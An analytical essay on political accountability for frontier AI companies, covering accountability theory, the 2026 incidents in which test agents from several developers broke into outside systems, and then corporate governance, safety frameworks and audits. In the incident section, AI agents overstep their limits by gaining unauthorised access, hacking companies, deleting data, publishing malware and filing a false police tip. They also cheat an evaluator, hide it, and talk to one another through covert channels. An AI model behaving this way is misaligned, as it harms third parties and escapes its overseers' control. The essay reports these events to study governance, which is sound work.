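# Political accountability for large AI developers and deployers, and where it is missing

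## What does it mean to be politically accountable for AI as a whole?

Political accountability is the duty of people who hold power to explain their decisions to a body that the public can influence and that can impose consequences on them. The idea developed around governments, where civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and members of parliament to voters. Artificial intelligence is a less familiar setting for it because private companies hold much of the power over the technology. A few of these companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), Meta, and SpaceX's AI division, xAI. Hundreds of millions of people use their most popular products, and many other companies, public agencies and armies, known as deployers, use their models in their own work.

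Discussions of accountability in AI often start from a single decision. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi's *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a bank that uses an AI system to judge whether a customer is creditworthy. If the judgment rests on discriminatory data, the customer can ask for an explanation and may get the decision revised. Accountability for AI as a whole also covers the products that make millions of such judgments, the corporate decisions behind those products, and the combined effect of everything that developers, deployers and users do.

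### Actor, forum and consequences

Mark Bovens wrote *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) when critics were complaining that the European Union suffered from accountability deficits. He wanted a definition of accountability narrow enough to settle whether a given official or agency was accountable at all. The paper traces the word to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England made landholders declare their possessions to royal agents, but today rulers account to citizens.

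He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is at issue, and the forum is the body to which the actor must answer, such as a court, an audit office or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify the conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency and consultation are often called accountability, but neither meets this definition. Information released to the public need not come under the scrutiny of any particular forum, and consultation gathers opinions before a decision without any judgment afterwards. A company can publish a long safety report and invite comments without anyone in particular being entitled to question it.

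Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires consequences. Some thought that reporting, justifying and debating were enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it an actor is merely volunteering information. On this view, the duty to explain and justify, often called answerability, is only half of accountability. For Bovens, consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they need not come from the forum itself. An audit office, for example, usually cannot enforce its findings, but it can pass them to a parliament that can put pressure on a minister.

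Accountability comes after the fact. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, illustrate this with the United States constitution, where the president's veto is a check on a decision still being made, while impeachment is a means of accountability for past conduct. The prospect of being held accountable later can still deter people beforehand.

### Political accountability and its neighbours

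Different forums judge different things. The table follows Bovens's classification, with market accountability added from Grant and Keohane.

| Kind | Forum | What the forum judges | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Voters, legislatures, ministers | Whether a decision served the public | Loss of office, new legislation |
| Legal | Courts | Whether the actor obeyed the law | Damages, fines, court orders |
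| Administrative | Regulators, inspectors, auditors | Compliance with statutes and set norms | Penalties, suspensions, critical reports |
| Professional | Peers and disciplinary tribunals | Whether the work met professional standards | Disciplinary measures |
| Market | Customers and investors | Price, quality, returns, reputation | Lost sales, dearer capital |

An AI company can face heavy pressure from courts and customers without being politically accountable. According to Grant and Keohane, courts apply a narrow test of whether the power-holder obeyed the law. Releasing a new model may be lawful even if most citizens think it reckless, and a court can do little about that. Customers can leave, but a person harmed by someone else's chatbot has no subscription to cancel. Shareholders can replace managers, but Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when a firm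 gains at the expense of outsiders.

The categories in the table can overlap. A regulator belongs under administrative accountability, but if it reports to a minister or a parliament, it is also indirectly accountable to voters. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability. Most forums that could hold an AI company to account on the public's behalf would have to work this way, because voters don't elect the heads of technology companies.

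### Who has a claim to an account?

Grant and Keohane find two incompatible answers in democratic thought to the question of whom an accountability forum, if one exists, should represent. On the delegation model, power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power, while on the participation model they answer to those affected by their decisions. The two models rarely conflict within a democratic state, because voters are both the source of the government's power and the people subject to it. Outside the state, the conflict appears immediately. For example, the World Bank answers to the governments that created and fund it, above all the richest ones, on the delegation model, but to the poor people who live with the results of its loans on the participation model.

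Companies are a harder case than the World Bank. Grant and Keohane observe that multinational firms gained their power without authorisation from any body even remotely representative of the world's people. If accountability comes only from delegation, a firm is accountable to nobody outside it except the state that chartered it. That conclusion is hard to accept for a company whose product shapes what hundreds of millions of people read and believe.

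The difficulty with participation is deciding who counts as affected. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, everyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at the meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Unlike a national electorate, the people an AI model affects are not on any list. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024), starts from the participation principle but finds that who is affected, and how much, is difficult to establish and may change quickly. He settles for states as the main instrument of democratic control, partly because they enforce laws. This is probably the only workable starting point, but a government that answers to its own voters has little reason to protect foreigners, and most users of an American chatbot may live abroad.

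A more basic objection is that a company's models are its property, and it owes the public no account of them beyond obeying the law. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that the owners of AI systems seldom produced them alone. The systems often include open-source software and technologies developed with public subsidies, and some developers trained theirs on data they acquired unjustly. This reply weakens an absolute claim of ownership but does not settle how much control the public should have.

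### One wrong answer at four levels

A chatbot might wrongly tell a woman that two medicines are safe to take together. Such errors have become less common, but according to *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026), developers cannot yet reduce them to a chosen level by investing in more infrastructure. Extensive human checking can do this, but it takes up most of the time the AI saves. Who should answer for the mistake depends on the level of aggregation, meaning the scale at which one considers the AI involved.

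At the lowest level, accountability concerns a single chatbot answer that harms someone. Such a case looks like an ordinary complaint, with one injured person, a record of the exchange and a few parties who might be to blame, such as the pharmacy chain that put the chatbot on its website or the developer of the underlying model.

The chatbot is also a product with hundreds of millions of users. If a hundred million of them each ask one question about medicines, and one answer in a thousand is wrong, then a hundred thousand people get bad advice, and most will never know. Developers need to justify that rate of error. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes how the statistical nature of machine learning lets them present mistakes as inevitable. In its example, the makers of a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent can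 call every misdiagnosis expected, so long as the detector performs as promised. It is also unclear whether developers owe an account to everyone who ran a heightened risk or only to the person who came to harm.

The product exists because the company decided to train the model and release it. Executives and engineers chose the data and the tests, decided how many errors to tolerate, and set the release date. None of these decisions is visible in the answer about the two medicines. A lawsuit over that answer might reveal some of them, but the judge would be deciding whether the company owed one patient compensation, not whether it should have released the model to the public in the spring.

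The highest level is the combined result of what all the companies and their users do. For example, a population might largely stop asking pharmacists for advice without anyone having decided that it should. Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes a similar difficulty with the systems governments use to judge individuals: the fault may lie in a system's decisions as a whole, but an appeal addresses only one of them.

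### The problem of many hands

Responsibility is harder to assign for the AI industry as a whole than for a single AI answer. Part of the reason is what Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson thought that blaming whoever is at the top, or blaming everybody, distorts the notion of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person had caused and how freely that person had acted.

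Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate the four layers at which she found it. In a software company, no one person is responsible for every development decision. Separate groups of engineers write separate parts of a system, which often relies on outside code. The system then interacts with other systems that may be unreliable, and the hardware can fail. Machine learning involves still more people. One team may define the task and assemble the data, another choose and train the model, and a third monitor it in use, so a bias in the data can grow along the way. Many firms also start from a model that many people at a larger company have already built and trained.

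Percy and d'Avila Garcez think it was reasonable in the early 2020s to centre accountability on the company that developed an application. They now spread accountability along a supply chain of model developers, application developers and users. This fairly describes how the industry works, but it risks letting each party blame the next.

Many hands make finding the responsible people harder, but not hopeless. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through a chain of models as a technical challenge that people can address. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, recommends describing the failure more precisely. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but particular people may have neglected the usual precautions in drilling the well. He concedes that the harm can still exceed the sum of everyone's blame.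 He therefore proposes appointing overseers in advance, whose duty is to watch for defects in the organisation and correct them or recommend changes. Everyone then knows whom to hold responsible if the overseers neglect that duty.

Another way around the problem is to treat the organisation itself as the actor. Bovens calls this corporate accountability, and it means a court or regulator does not have to find the guilty engineer. Thompson warns against relying on it alone, because it treats all members of the organisation as equally guilty or equally innocent. Still, it makes one organisation answerable for a product or a decision to release a model. It does not work for the industry as a whole, because the industry is not a legal person, has no chief executive, and has no member who can promise a change of course on behalf of the rest.

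### Four conditions, and two cases that meet them

From these ideas follow four conditions that any arrangement must meet to count as political accountability:

- There is an identifiable actor, a person or organisation that made the decision or has the duty to answer for it.
- There is a forum that the public can influence, directly by voting or indirectly through the institutions it elects.
- The forum has enough information to judge, including information that the actor would rather keep.
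- Someone can impose consequences in time to make a difference.

The words "in time" matter because a late remedy may leave the damage in place. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites Kentucky, where officials withdrew an error-prone automated system for detecting welfare fraud, but the deskilling of social work that came with it remained. Grant and Keohane would add that information and sanctions are not enough without some agreement on standards for judging. Much of AI policy still lacks that agreement.

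An elected mayor meets all four. Suppose the city's new bus network fails badly. Dozens of planners and contractors worked on it, but the mayor answers for the whole. The council can demand documents and question the mayor in public, auditors examine the spending, and local newspapers interview stranded passengers. The council may be able to withhold money, and voters can choose someone else at the next election. The mayor may also defend the scheme and win. Elections are an imprecise way to judge the bus network, since they happen only every few years and cover everything else the mayor has done, but the mayor cannot avoid being held to account.

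A supervised bank meets the conditions less directly, under an arrangement that some reformers would like to copy for AI. The bank is a licensed legal entity, so it is clear who must answer. Examiners have standing access to its books, so the supervisor does not have to wait for a customer to complain. The supervisor can order the bank to hold more capital, restrict its business or, in extreme cases, take away its licence. The public does not choose the supervisor, but elected legislators write its mandate, can question its leaders and can change the law. None of this guarantees good results. The financial crisis that began in 2007 is one of Thompson's three cases of major governmental failure.

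Arrangements can fall short of these two cases because accountability is either absent or weak. Bovens treats whether a relation of accountability exists as a yes-or-no question, and how well it works as a matter of degree. Accountability is absent if no forum has any power over the actor, and weak if the forum has power but learns too little or acts too late. Because Bovens's definition requires only that consequences be possible, a regulator that could stop a company but has never tried also counts as a forum. Nobody can be sure how effective its power is until a serious case tests it.

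## Who answered when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google admitted that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. Most of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests, which measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. None of the companies had intended the agents to attack real targets.

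### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The best-documented case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in early May on an internal service for distributing software. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the access.

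On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' heavy use of the service crashed it, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, added protections and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

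Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. After another internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators connected the agents to the breach. The company told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

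*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's own chronology makes the delay look worse, because the alert in June and the crash in July were further warnings. Responders had identified the agents' message board by 27 June, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about it on 5 and 6 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

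The public learned the details in stages. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's detailed account with OpenAI's brief one. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported that by the next day OpenAI had disclosed that the agents had also entered accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff told a security conference on 5 August that the incident's origins went back to May. The full technical report followed three weeks later.

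OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, when people had believed it was one or two, and that some 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). But the inquiry was small. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Redwood Research notes that the inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the company's response after the breach.

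On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, published a brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel found that the agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and that no human had directed the individual steps. The immediate lesson, according to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel was more worried that the way developers now train agents can leave the agents with aims that nobody gave them and a readiness to break safety rules deliberately and hide it. It concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people will keep control of more capable agents, though it did not estimate how likely a severe loss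 of control is. It reviewed options for decision-makers but made no recommendations.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In one case, a model attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, a model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

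The search had missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic's staff came across in August while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It disclosed the fourth case and the results of the wider search on 9 September. It notified everyone affected and signed an agreement giving METR wide access to records and employees for an initial eight weeks.

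In a separate case, the British government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic acknowledged this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Google did so after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). Irregular, a security startup, had run the tests for both Meta and Google. It said the Meta case involved the same test-environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

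### Government websites

By September the disclosures also involved public bodies. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had revealed six more incidents and planned a framework for disclosing such cases. On 24 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The portal held aggregate data, and the government said the agent had not reached any personal information. Albanese had just spoken by phone with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the incident.

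A day later OpenAI said that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, where they read publicly available information. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. On 28 September Transluce alerted the Canadian government to crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the national library and archives' website in May and June, which it did not confidently attribute to OpenAI.

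On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, while generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable, according to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, October 2026).

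### The four conditions

In most of these cases, the companies admitted that the agents were theirs, so a regulator or court would know which company to question. It is less clear who within each company should answer for what the agents did. According to OpenAI, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue was based on advice from "on-call response staff". Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a named person to answer for each consequential decision, including which incidents a company classes as minor. Irregular's part in the tests is another example of the problem of many hands, because a fault at one contractor can give several developers' agents internet access while each developer regards the test environment as someone else's work.

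Several public bodies could question the companies about the break-ins. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that a US House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing and that a group of state attorneys general instructed it to preserve records. OpenAI gave Canadian officials an initial briefing, and the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. But the companies gave their fullest public explanations in blog posts and technical reports, whose readers had no right to demand answers. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. This was internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, and customers and most officials could not see it.

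Information is the weakest of the conditions that the companies partly met. They held nearly all the evidence and decided what to release. Even the UN panel based its brief on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, a short investigation by METR, and wider research. The companies' first accounts could also mislead. In July Anthropic said its incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the internet was real and acted recklessly. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but for six weeks anyone judging the company had only the milder explanation.

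The companies chose the main consequences themselves. OpenAI stopped the tests and had shut down the model mainly responsible by 25 July. In late September it paused training of its most capable models. A spokesperson told Mills (2026) for *Scoop* that training would resume "only when we are confident" of further safeguards. Two days after announcing the pause, OpenAI delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). These measures disrupted the companies' work, but each company decided how long its own would last, and no outsider had the right to object when they ended.

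As of early December 2026, no authority is publicly known to have fined a developer, ordered it to stop testing or brought charges over these incidents. The European Commission may open formal investigations soon, but a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" so far (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Hugging Face complained to law enforcement, but no charges have been announced, and its chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

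Bovens would count reputational damage as a consequence, and the companies suffered some. OpenAI announced its training pause the day after the disclosures about US government websites, so the publicity may have hastened the pause. But a company's reputation suffers only if people find out what happened, and the company often controls when they do.

### Would the public have known anyway?

The companies can say in their defence that they found many of these cases themselves and chose to publish them, though this defence is much stronger for some incidents than for others. Anthropic also urged other developers to search their own records.

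| Incident | Date of incident | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 3 days; 8 days for OpenAI's role |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Anthropic | Over 7 months |
| Google's three cases | May | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry | About 4 months |
| Australian statistics portal | 18 June | Australia's prime minister | 14 weeks |
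| Canadian archives website | 28 May and 9 June | Transluce | About 4 months |
| False tip in Philadelphia | 18 July | Anthropic | 12 weeks |

It is strongest for Anthropic's own test cases and the false tip. The evidence was in the company's files, and the tip would probably have stayed in a spam folder, so the public might never have heard of them if Anthropic had said nothing. But Anthropic's first search followed OpenAI's disclosure, and it found the January case only because it was preparing records for outsiders.

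The defence is weaker in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigation had found an address belonging to OpenAI, so it might well have identified the source on its own. But without OpenAI's cooperation, the public would not have learned what happened inside the company, including the warnings in May and June and the number of agents involved.

Google's cases hardly support the defence, since the company spoke only after a journalist had asked. In another episode, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. This does not support the defence either, because OpenAI had apparently known about it for months before it became public in early September, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026).

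There is a fair argument for leniency towards companies that come forward, because harsh penalties could make them search less carefully next time. But leniency makes sense only if someone can tell whether a disclosure is complete. Mills reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken problematic steps. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known real-world harm. Many were not yet public, so outsiders could not check whether the companies had disclosed the worst of them.

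## Can boards, investors and outside auditors hold AI companies to account?

A company's directors can see records that outsiders cannot, and they can dismiss the chief executive. If directors oversaw safety well, the public would depend less on what a company chooses to disclose. But at most of the main AI developers, the founders control many of the votes that elect the directors. Anthropic and OpenAI have added bodies with a duty to humanity, but the public does not elect their members.

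| Company | Who elects the directors | Public body with a special say |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the founders' joint share decides the rest | None |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes at its parent, Alphabet | None |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority of votes | None |
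| SpaceX | Elon Musk, with a majority of votes | None |

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so a person harmed by one of Anthropic's models cannot sue to enforce it.

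Anthropic described its unusual structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board and can remove the directors it has elected. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists one empty seat and four trustees: the chief executive of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly, so they have less reason than ordinary shareholders to put profit first. But under rules that Anthropic published in 2023, sitting trustees choose their successors, and voters and elected officials have no part in the choice.

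The seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Public shareholders have the other 49.9 per cent and, according to the filing, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

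In principle the trust could therefore elect a board that dismissed Amodei. But the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The trust has used its power to appoint directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, but it has not publicly removed a director or blocked the release of a model.

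### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

In November 2023 the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but not enough support from employees and investors to make its decision last.

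OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation that runs the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware each obtained commitments before agreeing not to oppose the plan. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Delaware News (2025) lists similar commitments on the foundation's control and the priority of safety.

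OpenAI's structure comes closer to political accountability than any other frontier developer's, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee it and voters elect both of them. Senior OpenAI managers must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter. The OpenAI Foundation must give that office 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or mission, and either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco. However, the office has no vote on individual models, and the foundation's board may decide to give up its controlling shares.

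Critics doubt that the foundation is independent enough to use its powers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year, found that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control illusory because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The attempt to remove Altman is arguably such evidence, but its failure supports his wider point. The safety committee has not publicly overruled management on a release.

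The attorneys general have been more active. California opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and then served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware served its own (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California has since sued both the foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and answered subpoenas with little more than public material. The suit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which could also apply to a company without a foundation.

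### What investors can do

Investors have little formal power over most of these companies. Zuckerberg and Musk are both chief executives who hold a majority of shareholder votes, so either could soon replace a board that dismissed him. Meta's outside shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals for equal voting rights, but Zuckerberg has voted them down.

Giving shareholders more power would not necessarily help the public. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor who believes this has a financial reason to want faster development.

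Selling shares to the public improves the information available, because a company can face lawsuits and penalties if it misleads investors about important risks. In its filing, Anthropic warns of catastrophic or existential risks, though Mowshowitz thinks it still plays down the danger.

### Safety frameworks

Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, which lists dangerous capabilities, thresholds for them, and the safeguards a model needs once it crosses a threshold. Each company writes its own framework, decides whether its models have crossed a threshold, and can change the framework.

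Anthropic used that freedom in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the policy had committed the company to stop training or releasing more capable models if adequate safeguards were not ready, whatever other developers did. The new version dropped that commitment. Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one careful company would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on, and it promised to publish regular risk reports instead. The argument has some merit, but the company made the promise, judged that circumstances had changed and released itself from it. By November the policy had reached version 3.4.

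Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. California's agreement does not let the attorney general veto such changes. It requires advance notice only if OpenAI materially alters the safety committee's authority.

These rules can still affect what a company does. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). A company that regarded its standards as mere publicity would probably have found a way round them rather than give up a flagship release. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny that week over its agents' break-ins, so it is hard to know whether the same result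 would have stopped the release in a quieter month. OpenAI also set the bar itself and measured the model against it. When it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, no outsider had to agree that the problem was solved.

A framework can gain some legal force if a company misdescribes its own conduct. In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. If the court accepts this, OpenAI could face penalties for misleading people about its safeguards, even though no law required those particular policies. The risk of such penalties might lead a cautious company to promise less.

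### Transparency scores and audits

Outsiders can at least compare what companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, awards a point for each of 100 items that a company discloses about its data, computing power, models and their use. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 in 2024, partly because the researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14 each. The index measures disclosure, so a company can score highly by disclosing poor practices.

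The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade in its December 2025 index, a C+. The panel relied on public documents and a survey that companies could decline to answer, so it could not check most of what the companies said.

Auditors could check more if companies let them in. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define such an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information. They describe four levels of assurance:

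- **Level 1** is the best that auditors do now. They rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one particular system.
- **Level 2** involves more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **Level 3** takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
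- **Level 4**, also out of reach for now, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

An audit at today's level is therefore better at catching errors and weak arguments than at catching a company determined to hide something. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do these assessments, including METR, and would gain from a larger market. That doesn't undermine their account of what audits can't do, since it is unflattering to their own profession.

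### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had examined Anthropic several times before the company offered it much closer access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI taking over research and development. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

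Later reviews came with conditions that reduced their independence. When METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit. METR worked mainly from benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview, and had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. For a review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report, the company could redact any passage or veto publication, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

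On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, six companies are due to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

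The first major result of the closer access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

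The public can read this estimate but cannot properly check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and said it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR's terms allowed it to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much is missing.

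The August risk report shows why access to the evidence matters. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company called it plausible that the real figure was higher. One indicator in the private version implied 1.97. The public statement was not false, but a reader of the private version would have been much less sure that the speedup was still below two.

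Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's work may have contributed to that decision, but METR could not have compelled it. Unlike the audit offices in Bovens's account of accountability, which report to parliaments, METR had no public body with a duty to act on its findings.

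### Models in use inside the company

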